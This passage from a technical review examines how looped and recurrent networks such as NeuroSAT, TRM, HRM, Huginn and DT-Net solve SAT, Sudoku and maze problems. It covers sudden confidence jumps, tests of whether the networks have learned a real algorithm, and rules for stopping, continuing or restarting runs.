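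Studies of individual answers confirm that real reversals occur. *SanSi* (2026) followed 9,645 test items through all eight loops of a recurrent model. The answer changed only once, from wrong to right, in 20.0% of cases, and only once, from right to wrong, in 6.5%. *LoopCD* (2026) examined single words and symbols in Huginn's solutions to school maths problems and found that the leading candidate changed late at about 2–3% of positions. Replacing the new leading candidate with the strongest earlier alternative turned wrong solutions into right ones in 9.9% of cases and right ones into wrong ones in 23.9%, so the late changes helped more often than they hurt.

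An answer can therefore lead for several iterations and still be provisional. There is less evidence of this for answers with high confidence, because Cui and Ye's criterion only requires a lead, and an option can lead with 30%. *LoopCD* provides more direct evidence that high confidence can be temporary, even when the answer stays the same. It reports that "early over-confidence", in which Huginn's confidence drops during the run even though the eventual winner leads throughout the second half, was much more common than late changes.

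### Conflicting results on intermediate states

Cui and Ye conclude that Huginn searches. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had found little sign of step-by-step reasoning in the same network. It used arithmetic questions such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If Huginn worked in steps, the 6 should become prominent before the 7. In 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, both rose quickly in the first iterations, with no clear delay between them. In most examples the two swapped places around iteration 6, and Lu and colleagues left this swap for later work.

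They also found that the results depend heavily on the decoder. One decoder applied only the output matrix to a state, and the other passed the state through Huginn's two final layers first. After the fourth layer of the repeated block, the first decoder produced unrelated words such as "friendships", while the second produced digits from the same state. After the first layer, the pattern was reversed. A plateau could therefore appear or disappear depending on the layer and decoder. Cui and Ye applied the final layers to states from the end of the block. Lu and colleagues found that combination readable, so this problem probably does not affect Cui and Ye's curves.

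The two studies don't directly contradict each other. A network could compare four given options over many iterations without representing an intermediate result. But the leading option could also change without a search, because the cue for the right option may take longer to affect the output than the cue for a similar-sounding one. Cui and Ye varied the questions but didn't intervene on the hidden state, so they can't tell whether the network is searching or one cue is slower to take effect. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues more generally that researchers need controls and causal tests before treating patterns in hidden states as mechanisms.

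*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of a jump in a network of this type. The network has 30 million parameters and learned 2,000 made-up facts, and each question requires combining up to ten of them. As questions required more steps, the median iteration at which the network first answered correctly rose from 1 to 4. When the correct answer first had the highest logit, the gap between the top two logits typically changed by 5.8 to 8.0 in one iteration. This change was much larger than in other iterations where the top answer nearly changed, although the comparison included only 71 of those iterations and 274 jumps.

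The readout never showed the intermediate facts, and Lam-Muir concludes that the decision is made at the readout. By an angle-based measure, the state's direction changed only about one and a half times as much at the jump as before it, and then almost stopped changing. The state therefore moved substantially during the plateau with little effect on the logits. This would fit a solution that forms without appearing in the readout, but Lam-Muir used only the network's own readout and did not train a probe that might have found the missing facts. The study also does not establish whether the network uses the jump.

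### Verdicts for the networks tested

NeuroSAT's late cluster separation appears in a two-dimensional projection of one run, which is weaker evidence than a trained probe would provide. But in all 128 dimensions, separation is too easy to find. The formula has 80 literals, and a flat boundary can separate 80 points in 128 dimensions however they are labelled, unless the points are arranged in some special way. Separation within one formula therefore proves nothing, and a probe has to learn from some formulas and predict the assignments of others.

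Krishna and colleagues found that once TRM reaches a solution, it almost always keeps it, and that small disturbances grow in unsolved runs and mostly shrink in solved ones. These results are the closest match to the first two conditions for a decision. However, they measured the distance between disturbed and undisturbed states, and a large distance does not guarantee a different answer. TRM's logits can carry partial information about the solution while the grid is still wrong, which is some evidence against the third condition.

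No network in the table has had all four tests, so a decision at the jump remains unproven for each of them.

| Network | Tests so far | What they support | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | Projection of one run, decoding after the jump | The state contains a solution after the jump | Probe tested on new formulas, disturbances, new readout |
| TRM | Persistence, growth of disturbances | Solved states are mostly stable, unsolved ones are sensitive | Effect of disturbances on answers, probe for the final answer |
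| HRM | Zeroing, swaps, probes of the current grid | The slow state strongly influences Sudoku answers from early on | Swaps aligned with the jump, probe for the final answer |
| Huginn | Decoding at every iteration, edits to the state | Early answers can be provisional | Confident reversals in single runs, edits before and after them |
| Lam-Muir's network | Logits and state changes at every iteration | The logits jump, then the state's direction settles | Trained probe, disturbances, new readout |

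## Testing whether the network has learned an algorithm

A network that settles on its answer at the jump could have recognised a familiar pattern, or it could have followed a procedure that works on any problem of the same kind. Only the procedure counts as an algorithm here. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* sets a similar standard, a "correct and interpretable algorithm that scales to harder problems". Three kinds of evidence would support the claim that a network has learned one:

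- Scaling: with the same weights, the network solves larger problems than it saw in training if it runs for more iterations.
- Steps: its intermediate states match the steps of a method that someone can name and write down.
- Failures: it fails on the problems where that method fails and succeeds where the method succeeds.

Failures are especially useful for telling methods apart, because two different methods that both solve a Sudoku give the same grid. A jump in confidence doesn't show how the network reached the answer or whether the same procedure would work on another problem.

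### NeuroSAT on larger and unfamiliar formulas

The best evidence that NeuroSAT learned a procedure is its success on formulas far larger than any in its training. It solved a quarter of the satisfiable formulas with 200 variables when it ran about four times longer than in training. A formula of that size has 2¹⁶⁰ times as many possible assignments as one with 40 variables, so blind guessing can't explain the successes.

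The formulas it missed may have been too hard, or just too unlike its training data. Results from Mojžíšek and colleagues help separate the two explanations. They trained one network on formulas with up to 40 variables and another on formulas with up to 100, using satisfying assignments as targets, and tested both with at most 100 iterations. The table gives the share of satisfiable formulas solved:

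| Variables in the test formula | Trained on up to 40 | Trained on up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| 100 | 48.3% | 58.7% |
| 200 | 17.0% | 68.2% |
| 400 | 3.0% | 36.5% |

At 400 variables, the network trained on larger formulas solved twelve times as many as the network trained on smaller ones. The difficulty of large formulas therefore can't fully explain the second network's failures, which are partly due to what it learned. More iterations might not have helped it much, because its successful runs at that size took only 41 on average. The figures may be noisy, since the network trained on up to 100 variables did better at 200 than at 100, which is hard to explain.

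Selsam and colleagues also tested NeuroSAT on a different kind of formula. They generated 600 small random graphs, with ten nodes and seventeen edges on average, and wrote twelve problems about each graph as formulas, such as whether three colours are enough to give every pair of connected nodes different colours, or whether some group of four nodes is fully connected. Of the 7,200 formulas, 4,888 were satisfiable. NeuroSAT ran for 512 iterations on each formula, about twenty times as many as in training, and clustering its literal vectors gave a correct solution for 85% of the satisfiable ones.

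Survey propagation did not converge to a solution on any of the 4,888 problems. Selsam and colleagues infer that NeuroSAT "has synthesized a qualitatively different algorithm". The result makes it unlikely that the network closely imitates survey propagation, but it gives weaker support for the broader inference.

Survey propagation works best on large random formulas, whose graphs have few short loops. The graph problems produce small formulas with many short loops, where its estimates are unreliable. The problems also contain symmetries. If three colours are interchangeable, each node has each colour in exactly a third of all solutions, so even perfect estimates don't favour any one colouring. Selsam and colleagues used a version with extra "reinforcement" messages that push the estimates towards one solution, but this version failed every time.

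A method that fails on every problem also gives no pattern of failures to compare with NeuroSAT's. If it had solved half of the formulas, we could check whether NeuroSAT solved the same half. The paper doesn't include a simple local search either, which would have shown how difficult these formulas are and might have matched NeuroSAT's pattern of successes.

Hůla and colleagues made a more informative comparison with belief propagation, running it and a smaller version of NeuroSAT once on five kinds of satisfiable formula. These included Latin square problems, which involve grids where every number appears once in each row and column, and circuit problems, which encode arithmetic on binary numbers.

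| Problem | Average number of variables | NeuroSAT | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, SR(40) | 40 | 80.0% | 42.3% |
| Logical circuits | 131 | 85.2% | 0.5% |
| Latin squares, 8×8 | 134 | 56.5% | 32.5% |
| Latin squares, 9×9 | 197 | 47.5% | 15.0% |
| Sudoku, 9×9 | 246 | 17.5% | 6.0% |

NeuroSAT has its best result on the circuits, where belief propagation has its worst, which suggests that the two work differently. On the other problems, the two methods' results fall in the same order, but this is also the order of the problems by size, so many methods would probably produce it. The published results are totals, so they don't show whether the formulas that belief propagation solved are a subset of those NeuroSAT solved.

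### Three methods on one small formula

Researchers have compared NeuroSAT and its descendants with belief propagation, with a kind of continuous optimisation called semidefinite relaxation, and with local search. The satisfiable formula from the first section is small enough to work through all three by hand:

- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or c
- a or not c

Its solutions make a and c true and leave b free.

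Belief propagation starts with a 50% estimate for every variable. If a is false, "a or b" holds only if b is true, which has a probability of one half. The other two clauses that contain a without negation each contribute another factor of one half, so "a false" gets a weight of 1/8. If a is true, the only clause containing a that can fail is "not a or c", so "a true" gets a weight of 1/2. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 80% for a. For c, the two clauses balance, so it stays at 50% in the first round. Later rounds use the new estimates, but each variable's message to a clause leaves out what that clause contributed. The estimate for a rises to 90% and then 96%, while c rises to 86% and then 95%. The estimate for b stays at 50%.

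Semidefinite relaxation replaces each variable with an arrow of length one and adds a fixed arrow, T, that stands for "true". A variable counts as true if its arrow points roughly the same way as T and as false if it points the opposite way. To see how a clause becomes a number, first let the arrows take only the values 1 and −1, with T = 1. The clause "a or b" is then worth

1 − (1 − Ta)(1 − Tb)/4,

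which is 0 if both variables are false and 1 otherwise. Multiplying this out leaves only products of pairs, Ta, Tb and ab. The relaxation lets the arrows point in any direction and replaces each product with the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. For the whole formula, the four clauses add up to

3 + ½ cos(T, a) + ½ cos(a, c).

The arrow for b drops out because its two clauses cancel. The total reaches its maximum of 4, the number of clauses, when a points the same way as T and c points the same way as a. Both a and c are then true, which is the correct solution.

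One way to find the maximum is to move one arrow at a time to its best position. For a, that is halfway between T and c, and for c it is where a is. Suppose T points at 0°, a at −120° and c at 120°. In the first round, a moves to 60°, then c moves there too. In the next two rounds, they move to 30° and then 15°, and the total approaches 4.

A greedy local search holds a true or false value for every variable and changes whichever variable leaves the fewest clauses violated. Suppose it starts with b true and a and c false, which violates "a or not b". Changing c would raise the number of violated clauses to two. Changing a repairs the violated clause but breaks "not a or c", so the count stays at one. If the search accepts this change even though the count hasn't dropped, changing c next solves the formula.

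| Round | Belief propagation: probability that a is true | Relaxation: total, out of 4 | Local search: violated clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 2.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 80% | 3.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 90% | 3.93 | 0 |
| 3 | 96% | 3.98 | 0 |

Belief propagation and the relaxation move gradually toward the solution, whereas the local search shows no improvement until it finishes. All three are algorithms, so following a known algorithm does not determine the shape of the curve.

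The unsatisfiable version of the formula, which ends in "not a or not c", also fits the relaxation well. Its four clauses add up to exactly 3 whichever way the arrows point, so the pulls on the arrows cancel and they stay scattered. In larger unsatisfiable formulas the pulls don't cancel exactly, but they still conflict. A readout that detects whether the vectors have formed two groups could therefore recognise most satisfiable formulas without separately checking the assignment.

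### Which method the network resembles

Hůla and colleagues tested the last idea directly. They removed the voting layer and classified formulas only by how cleanly the literal vectors split into two clusters. This gave the same 85% accuracy as the original readout.

They then measured the relaxation's total on several hundred formulas with two literals per clause, using the network's own literal vectors as arrows. The total rose with each iteration and levelled off somewhat below the value a standard solver found. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had to estimate the arrow for "true" by averaging literals that were true in the final solution, and any procedure that ends with the literals in the right clusters will raise the total along the way. A stricter test would compare the direction of each update with the direction in which the total rises fastest.

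Another of their experiments suggests that NeuroSAT does more than optimise. They wrote a similar objective for clauses of any length and adjusted the vectors directly to improve it, without a network. This classified about 65% of formulas correctly, while a network trained on the same objective reached about 73%. NeuroSAT, trained only on whether each formula is satisfiable, reached about 85%. If NeuroSAT were just optimising this objective step by step, it would be unlikely to beat direct optimisation by 20 percentage points.

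The evidence for belief propagation is that the vectors can serve as estimates. Hůla and colleagues used them for decimation, fixing the variables whose vectors were closest to the average vector for "true" or "false" before running a second pass. With 16 random starts and one second pass, the network solved 94% of satisfiable SR(40) formulas, compared with 89% from 32 random starts without a second pass. The vectors therefore contain useful information about single variables even when the run fails, but this doesn't show that the network computes that information the way belief propagation does.

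Li, Guo and Si (2023), in *G4SATBench*, compared the networks with conventional solvers instead. They first looked for signs of backtracking search. Modern backtracking solvers derive new clauses from each dead end to avoid repeating the same mistake, and they can solve a formula that already includes these learned clauses in only a few steps. NeuroSAT trained on ordinary random formulas correctly classified 84.6% of medium-sized formulas with learned clauses, while a version trained on formulas with learned clauses got 100%. (The caption of the results table reverses the two figures, but the paper's text supports this reading.) Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary training does not teach the network this kind of search. The result is suggestive, but the extra clauses also make the formulas look unlike the training data, which could hurt a network whatever method it uses.

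To test for local search, Li and colleagues decoded an assignment after every iteration and counted the violated clauses and the variables that had changed. At first, many variables changed at once and the number of violated clauses fell quickly. Later, few variables changed, and most networks settled on one assignment even if it still violated some clauses. They compare this to GSAT, a greedy local search, though GSAT changes only one variable at a time. NeuroSAT trained only to classify formulas behaved much like the networks trained to produce assignments.

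Mojžíšek and colleagues observed the same course, with a fast drop in violated clauses followed by slow improvement, but describe it as continuous optimisation of the number of satisfied clauses. Both descriptions fit that curve, so it can't decide between them. Other findings can:

- Different random starts often lead to different solutions, and some runs get stuck. The true semidefinite relaxation has no inferior peaks to get stuck on, so Mojžíšek and colleagues conclude that the network's implicit objective must be of a different kind.
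- An ordinary local search remembers only its current assignment, so rounding every vector to "true" or "false" during a run should cost it nothing. In a variant of the network that Mojžíšek and colleagues built to work with such rounding, accuracy on formulas with 100 variables was 68.7% when they rounded every 20 iterations and 76.2% when they rounded every 50, with 300 iterations in total. The vectors seem to contain useful information that the assignment lacks, although the procedure also adds noise at each rounding.

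Reports also conflict on what happens in unsolved runs. Selsam and colleagues describe a search that continues indefinitely, and NeuroSAT does solve some formulas only after hundreds of iterations. Li and colleagues report that most of their networks settle on a wrong assignment and rarely leave it. The networks differed in their training and in the formulas they ran on, so both accounts may be accurate.

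NeuroSAT shares one failure with belief propagation because of its design. The earlier two-cluster example ("a or b", "not a or not b") stays the same if a and b are swapped or both are negated. Because the original NeuroSAT starts all literals with the same vector, the four literals keep identical vectors at every iteration, and clustering can't recover a solution. Belief propagation stays at 50% for both variables, while a local search solves the example with at most one change. NeuroSAT would fail this way with any weights, so the shared failure isn't evidence of what the network learned. Rounding errors can break such ties. This may explain why NeuroSAT often solved graph-colouring problems, which have a similar symmetry, unless the encoding already treated the colours differently.

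The closest description so far of what NeuroSAT does is a continuous search that changes many variables at once, reduces the number of violated clauses and can get stuck. This describes a family of methods rather than a named algorithm. Hůla and colleagues say that the precise mechanism is still unknown, and Mojžíšek and colleagues leave deriving the network's update equations from an explicit objective to future work. There is therefore partial evidence that NeuroSAT scales, and its steps loosely match a known family of methods, but no known method has the same failures.

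### Mazes as a control

Mazes are a useful control because they can be solved by simple, well-known methods. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed in 2021 that recurrent networks trained on 9×9 mazes could solve 13×13 ones when run for more iterations. Their answers often deteriorated, though, when the networks ran for much longer than in training.

*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) addressed this with two changes. First, the network receives the maze again at every iteration. Second, for part of the training, the network runs for a random number of iterations without learning from them, and is then trained to reach the solution from that half-finished state within a further random number of iterations. This prevents it from relying on the iteration count and trains it to improve partial answers. After training on 9×9 mazes, the network solved many mazes as large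 as 201×201, scaling far better than NeuroSAT.

The steps and failures of this network, called DT-Net, suggest that it uses dead-end filling. In each round, this method fills in every open cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. In any maze without loops, this shortens each dead end by one cell per round until only the route remains. If there is a loop, none of its cells ever becomes a dead end, so the final answer still contains the whole loop.

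*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* tested DT-Net on mazes with loops, which were absent from its training data. Its accuracy fell sharply as the number of loops increased, and its answers kept the loops, just as dead-end filling would. Running more than 30 iterations did not help, which is also consistent with dead-end filling, because that method has nothing left to do once the dead ends are gone. The network's output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops.

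That percentage somewhat overstates the match because it combines mazes with and without loops. A maze without loops has only one correct route, so any network that solves it gives the same answer as dead-end filling. Only mazes with loops can distinguish between methods.

DT-Net also fails on some mazes that dead-end filling would solve. In training, the start was always at the end of a corridor, with one open neighbour. When the start could have several, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes dropped from 100% to 72%, and accuracy was lower the more open neighbours the start had. The share of failures stayed about the same as the mazes got larger, so testing only on larger mazes would have missed the problem. The paper concludes that DT-Net has learned dead-end filling only approximately.

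Retraining on data that included even a small share of mazes with loops greatly improved the results on such mazes. The paper could not identify the method the retrained networks used. A network can therefore get better at a task while its algorithm, if it has one, becomes harder to identify.

DT-Net also shows that a network can run an algorithm without its hidden state settling. Its state alternated between two points on one 19×19 maze and between two loops on a 69×69 maze, yet both answers were correct and stayed correct.

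If DT-Net fills dead ends, the number of wrong cells in a single maze should fall steadily rather than suddenly as the dead ends shrink. The published accuracy curves are averages over many mazes, so they cannot show whether this happens.

Another task from the same 2022 study shows why the answer can depend on which signal is measured. In a prefix sum, each output bit indicates whether the number of ones up to that position is odd or even. Networks trained on 32-bit strings also solved 512-bit strings. Suppose that a network passes a running result from left to right, ten positions per iteration. The number of correct bits then grows steadily, but the output for bit 300 stays at 50% for about 30 iterations and becomes certain as soon as the running result arrives. This sudden transition in confidence would occur even though the process moves at constant speed and involves no search.

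The recurrent relational network of Palm, Paquet and Winther is harder to assess. It solved slightly more hard Sudokus with twice the iterations, but the grids were the same size as in training, so this is only weak evidence of scaling. Selsam and colleagues believe the network learned a local search, as they think NeuroSAT did, because the two have similar designs. They didn't compare the networks' steps or failures. The success rates count solved puzzles, so they don't show whether confidence jumps within a single run.

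### Jumps with and without an algorithm

A network may or may not have learned an algorithm, and its runs may or may not jump. That gives four combinations. The table lists a constructed example for each, and the trained network that comes closest to it:

| Algorithm | Jump | Constructed example | Closest trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Local search on the three-variable formula | NeuroSAT, whose method is only loosely identified |
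| Yes | No | Semidefinite relaxation on the same formula | DT-Net, if single runs turn out to be gradual |
| No | Yes | The one-number example from the first section | NeuroUNSAT, if its confidence rises suddenly |
| No | No | A running average that drifts towards a guess based on the number of clauses | None identified |

No trained network clearly belongs in any of the four rows. NeuroUNSAT becomes highly confident when it detects one of three memorised contradictions, but Selsam and colleagues don't report how quickly. The version of NeuroSAT that predicts the value of each literal has no visible transition, but its procedure is unknown, so it could belong in either of the two rows without a jump. HRM and TRM do jump, but no one has matched their steps to a named method. If Ren and Liu are right that HRM is "guessing", it belongs in the third row.

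These gaps exist because studies have rarely measured both properties in the same network. All four combinations are possible, since there are constructed examples of each. A jump is evidence that a network has learned an algorithm only if jumps are more common in networks that have learned one than in networks that haven't. Too few networks have been classified on both properties to estimate either rate.

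DT-Net would be the easiest to classify, because the behavior of its suspected method, dead-end filling, can be predicted exactly. One could draw two mazes with the same route, one with dead ends of at most 10 cells and the other with a dead end of 40, and count the wrong cells after every iteration. If the network fills dead ends, the count should fall steadily in both mazes and take about four times as many iterations to reach zero in the second. The errors should disappear from the closed end of each corridor first.

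## Using the transition to stop, continue or restart a run

After each iteration, whoever runs the network can accept the current answer, let the run continue or restart it. A jump in confidence is mainly useful for deciding when to accept an answer, because it often happens when the network reaches the right one. The plateau is much less useful for deciding whether to continue or restart, because until confidence jumps, a run that will succeed can look the same as one that never will.

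### Four signals and their costs

The signal that takes the least compute is the halting output that HRM and TRM already have. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) describes it as a single linear layer applied to one position of the hidden state. The layer has about a thousand weights in a network of millions.

Confidence also requires no extra computation, since the readout already produces it, but one still has to combine a Sudoku solver's 81 cell confidences into a single figure. The halting output doesn't need this step because its training target applies to the whole grid.

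Measuring the hidden-state update requires keeping the previous state in memory and subtracting it from the new one. The size of the difference shows whether the state is changing more slowly, without using the answer.

The fourth signal is a check of the answer by a program outside the network. For Sudoku, the program checks the 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirms that the given digits are unchanged. For SAT, it checks every clause. Either check takes far less computation than one iteration and never accepts a wrong answer. But a failed check doesn't show whether to continue or restart, and some answers, such as "unsatisfiable", have no quick check in general.

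### How a network learns when to halt

Adaptive computation time methods let a network learn how many iterations to run on each input. HRM's version has two outputs, one for halting and one for continuing, trained with Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the eventual reward of each option. Jolicoeur-Martineau explains that this takes an additional forward pass to check whether stopping later would have been better.

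TRM keeps only one halting logit, q, and trains it as a yes/no classifier. With σ for the sigmoid function, the loss is

−ln σ(q) if the current grid is exactly right, and −ln(1 − σ(q)) if it is not.

At q = 2, the loss is 0.13 for a correct grid and 2.13 for a wrong one. Like the loss on NeuroSAT's output, this one rewards calibrated probabilities, so a logit of 0 means even odds that the grid is correct. Training moves on to another puzzle once q rises above 0.

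The halting output was originally meant to save training time. HRM uses an average of fewer than 2 of its 16 segments per Sudoku-Extreme puzzle in training. In the standard evaluation, both networks run all 16 segments regardless of the halting output, so their published accuracies don't measure how well that output works as a stopping rule.

Halting during training also affects what the network learns. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) trained a TRM-style network with three halting schemes. The network solved 75.4% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles without early halting and 84.8% with a learned halting output, but only 13.6% when training on each puzzle stopped as soon as the grid was actually correct. This may be because the network then got no practice at keeping a solved grid unchanged, whereas a learned output often halts a little late and so provides some.

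The halting output, q, can also go through a confidence transition. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* plots q for TRM on several kinds of logic puzzle. In runs that succeed late, q is negative throughout the plateau and jumps at the same iteration as the share of correct cells. By the end, q averages about +6 in successful runs and −6 in failed ones. During the plateau, however, it is negative in both, so a negative q is a reason not to accept the current answer, but it can't be used to tell which runs are worth continuing.

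### Why a settled run can still be wrong

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| State has settled | Finished run: accept | Spurious fixed point: restart |
| State is still moving | Solved before settling: accept | Unfinished run: continue, up to a limit |

The size of the update shows which row a run is in, and checking its answer against the task's rules shows which column. A stopping rule that uses only the update size will stop runs at spurious fixed points, where the answer is wrong. It will also fail to stop networks such as the maze solver DT-Net, whose state can cycle indefinitely while its answer stays correct.

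One small update is not enough to show that a settled answer will not change. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* gives a sufficient condition. The answer is final if all future updates add up to less than the decision margin, which is the distance the state can move in any direction without changing the decoded answer.

Suppose the latest update has size 0.1 and each update is 0.8 times the one before. The total remaining movement, including this update, is 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. If the factor is 0.98, the total is 5, ten times as much for the same latest update. Updates that shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... approach zero but have an infinite sum, so they never meet the condition. Near a saddle point, a run's updates shrink and later grow again, and no rule based on past updates can exclude this.

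Huang and colleagues show that a small enough update guarantees the right answer if the run is in the basin of a stable fixed point that decodes correctly by a clear margin. Near a spurious fixed point, they write, a small update "certifies convergence, not correctness".

Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, use a signal more closely tied to correctness. Their solver learns an energy for each pair of values in different cells, and the grid's energy is the sum of these. The search stops when the grid's energy is no more than a small tolerance above that of the training solutions. A wrong grid can be a local minimum, but its energy should still be too high to stop the search.

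### Scoring a stopping rule

A stopping rule can make two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong answer, or it can waste iterations. Here, an iteration is wasted if the answer was already right or if the run ends without a right answer. Take 100 made-up Sudoku runs with a budget of 16 iterations:

- 60 runs are right from iteration 4 on.
- 25 runs show the same wrong grid from iteration 6 to 11 and are right from iteration 12 on.
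- 10 runs show the same wrong grid from iteration 6 on.
- 5 runs show a different wrong grid at every iteration.

In the first three groups, the grid changes at every iteration until the first iteration listed. Suppose the halting output turns positive one iteration after each solution, and at iteration 6 in two of the ten stuck runs. A run that reaches iteration 16 without meeting its rule returns no answer.

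| Rule | Right answers | Wrong acceptances | Wasted iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 16 iterations and accept the result | 85 | 15 | 1,060 |
| Accept a grid that appears three times in a row | 60 | 35 | 480 |
| Accept when the halting output is positive | 85 | 2 | 305 |
| Accept when the grid passes the rule check | 85 | 0 | 240 |

Waiting for a repeated grid saves 580 iterations compared with the fixed budget, but it accepts 20 more wrong answers because it stops the late runs during their plateau. It is better than the fixed budget only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth fewer than 29 iterations. The rule check uses the fewest iterations and accepts the fewest wrong answers, and it wastes iterations only on the 15 runs that never succeed.

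In real networks, stopping based on halting outputs saves many iterations with little loss of accuracy. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* tested several stopping rules, including one that requires the halting condition to hold at consecutive iterations. On Sudoku, TRM stopped about twice as early and lost at most 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, while HRM stopped 1.5 times as early and lost none. On mazes, the networks stopped about five to eight times as early. When noise was added, the networks often lost correct answers in later iterations, so stopping early helped. It raised one TRM's accuracy from 29.8% to 52.9%.

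Many of the accepted answers can be wrong even when accepting early loses little accuracy, because an answer that would have stayed wrong until iteration 16 doesn't add to the loss. Someone who has to trust individual answers needs to know what share of the accepted ones are wrong.

Huang and colleagues used halting to make long runs affordable. These are their results on a smaller test set called Sudoku-Lite:

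| Maximum iterations | Accuracy, always running to the maximum | Accuracy with halting | Average iterations with halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84.3% | 84.0% | 5.4 |
| 64 | 90.9% | 90.1% | 10.9 |
| 256 | 94.6% | 93.7% | 23.8 |
| 1,024 | 96.1% | 95.3% | 58.7 |

When the network could halt early and was allowed up to 1,024 iterations, it used fewer iterations on average than a fixed run of 64 and solved 4.4 percentage points more of the puzzles. Halting early reduces computation in practice only if the software immediately replaces finished puzzles with new ones, as it did in this experiment. In the HRM evaluation that Ge and colleagues describe, by contrast, each batch runs until its slowest puzzle is done.

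### From 2.6% to 99.8% on Sudoku-Extreme

*Equilibrium Reasoners* (May 2026) is also the name of the networks that Huang and colleagues developed. They built them up from an ordinary feed-forward network, one change at a time:

| Change | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 42 blocks of layers, each with its own weights | 2.6% |
| Two blocks, applied 21 times | 32.6% |
| 16 iterations of this, with a weight update after each | 74.7% |
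| Separate fast and slow states | 76.5% |
| Learned halting during training | 84.8% |
| Random starting states and noise during training | 86.4% |
| 64 iterations at test time | 93.0% |
| 128 random starts of 64 iterations each | 99.8% |

The feed-forward network solved 93.8% of its training puzzles, so it had mostly memorised them. The headline comparison of 2.6% with 99.8% therefore combines several effects. Better architecture and training account for the rise from 2.6% to 86.4%. Extra computing at test time then cuts failures from 13.6% to 7.0% with longer runs, and to 0.2% with many starts. This takes 8,192 times as many layer applications as the feed-forward network needs.

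Without a rule check, a person with 128 answers needs another way to choose one. Huang and colleagues compared a majority vote with picking the run whose last three updates were smallest on average. In ordinary TRM, picking this most settled run could do worse than voting, because some runs had settled on wrong answers. After training with random starts and noise, it did as well as voting or better. Training therefore made convergence a useful sign of correctness in these networks.

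Whether to stop, continue or restart a run depends on which attractors the network has for the puzzle and how large their basins are. If no attractor decodes to the right answer, neither more iterations nor new starts will help. If right and wrong attractors coexist, new starts help most. If the right attractor has a small basin, new starts help a run enter it and more iterations help the run settle there. If the right attractor has a large basin, longer runs are usually enough. These situations are easy to tell apart on puzzles with known solutions, but much harder to tell apart on a new puzzle.

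Hoover and colleagues retrained the network three times and averaged 99.5% on Sudoku-Extreme, close to the published figure. On mazes, their runs fell short of the published 93.0%. Their energy-based solver reached 99.996% on Sudoku-Extreme with about 100,000 times less computing per puzzle. They warn against using such easily solved benchmarks to judge how well looped networks scale, and their warning applies to most of the evidence in this section.

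### Choosing among noisy runs

*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* runs many copies of TRM without retraining it, adds random noise to each copy's state at every iteration, and takes the answer with the highest halting output. On five kinds of logic puzzle, 100 runs of 16 iterations raised accuracy from about 80% to 94.6%. At least one run was right in 96.0% of puzzles, so choosing by halting output missed few of the available solutions. A majority vote reached only 86.2%, because the right answer is often rare among the runs. A single run of 1,600 iterations, which takes the same amount of computing, reached 83.4%.

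Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, applied this method to networks that pass messages on a graph. Each node gets its own halting logit q_v, trained on whether that node's value is right. The network combines them as

q = −ln Σ_v e^(−q_v),

which is close to the lowest logit. If 80 Sudoku cells have a logit of 6 and one has −2, the result is about −2, so one doubtful cell keeps the run going. Many slight doubts also add up. If all 81 cells have a logit of 4, or 98% each, the result is −0.4 and the run continues.

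For SAT, the halting output scores clauses instead of variables. The table shows the share of satisfiable formulas that the 65,000-parameter network and a 430,000-parameter version of NeuroSAT each solved. For the two largest sizes, the networks were trained on formulas with 40 to 200 variables.

| Formulas | NeuroSAT | One run | Best of 64 noisy runs | With recorded deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
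| SR, 10–40 variables | 79.8% | 79.1% | 89.6% | 99.7% |
| SR, 40–200 variables | 37.3% | 36.6% | 55.8% | 72.5% |
| SR, 200–400 variables | 5.2% | 8.0% | 26.7% | 12.3% |
| 3-SAT, 200–300 variables | 11.3% | 17.7% | 44.8% | 29.5% |

With one run, the new network performs about as well as NeuroSAT except on the largest formulas. Most of its advantage comes from making 64 attempts, which NeuroSAT did not get. The last column shows results for a different method, which fixes some variables between steps, checks the clauses and restarts after a contradiction. This method does best on the smaller formulas but worse than the noisy runs on the largest.

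Choosing by the halting output is also unnecessary for satisfiable formulas, because checking all 64 assignments against the clauses would solve at least as many of them, and possibly more.

The method used to pick an answer from several runs can matter a lot, as results on N-Queens show. In this task, N queens must be placed on an N×N chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Salvatori and colleagues trained on 10×10 boards and tested on larger ones. With a rule check to pick the answer, noisy runs were nearly perfect on boards up to 20×20, but with the halting output they did no better than a single run without noise. The halting output may not have worked on boards larger than those used in training, since *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* got a large gain from it on 16×16 boards, from 48.1% to 75.5%.

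Corbett, Sood and colleagues, in *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, used TRM-style halting outputs to favour promising runs while they were in progress. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 85.9% to 98.0%, but the halting output was a poor guide on a set of hard mazes. Their diagnostics detected this without using the solutions.

### When more iterations do not help

*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (August 2026) trained many small recurrent networks for 16 iterations and tested them with up to 128. It sorted them by the average rate at which the fastest-growing small disturbance grew or shrank. A network is settling if that disturbance shrinks by more than about 5% per iteration, drifting if it grows by more than about 5%, and marginal otherwise.

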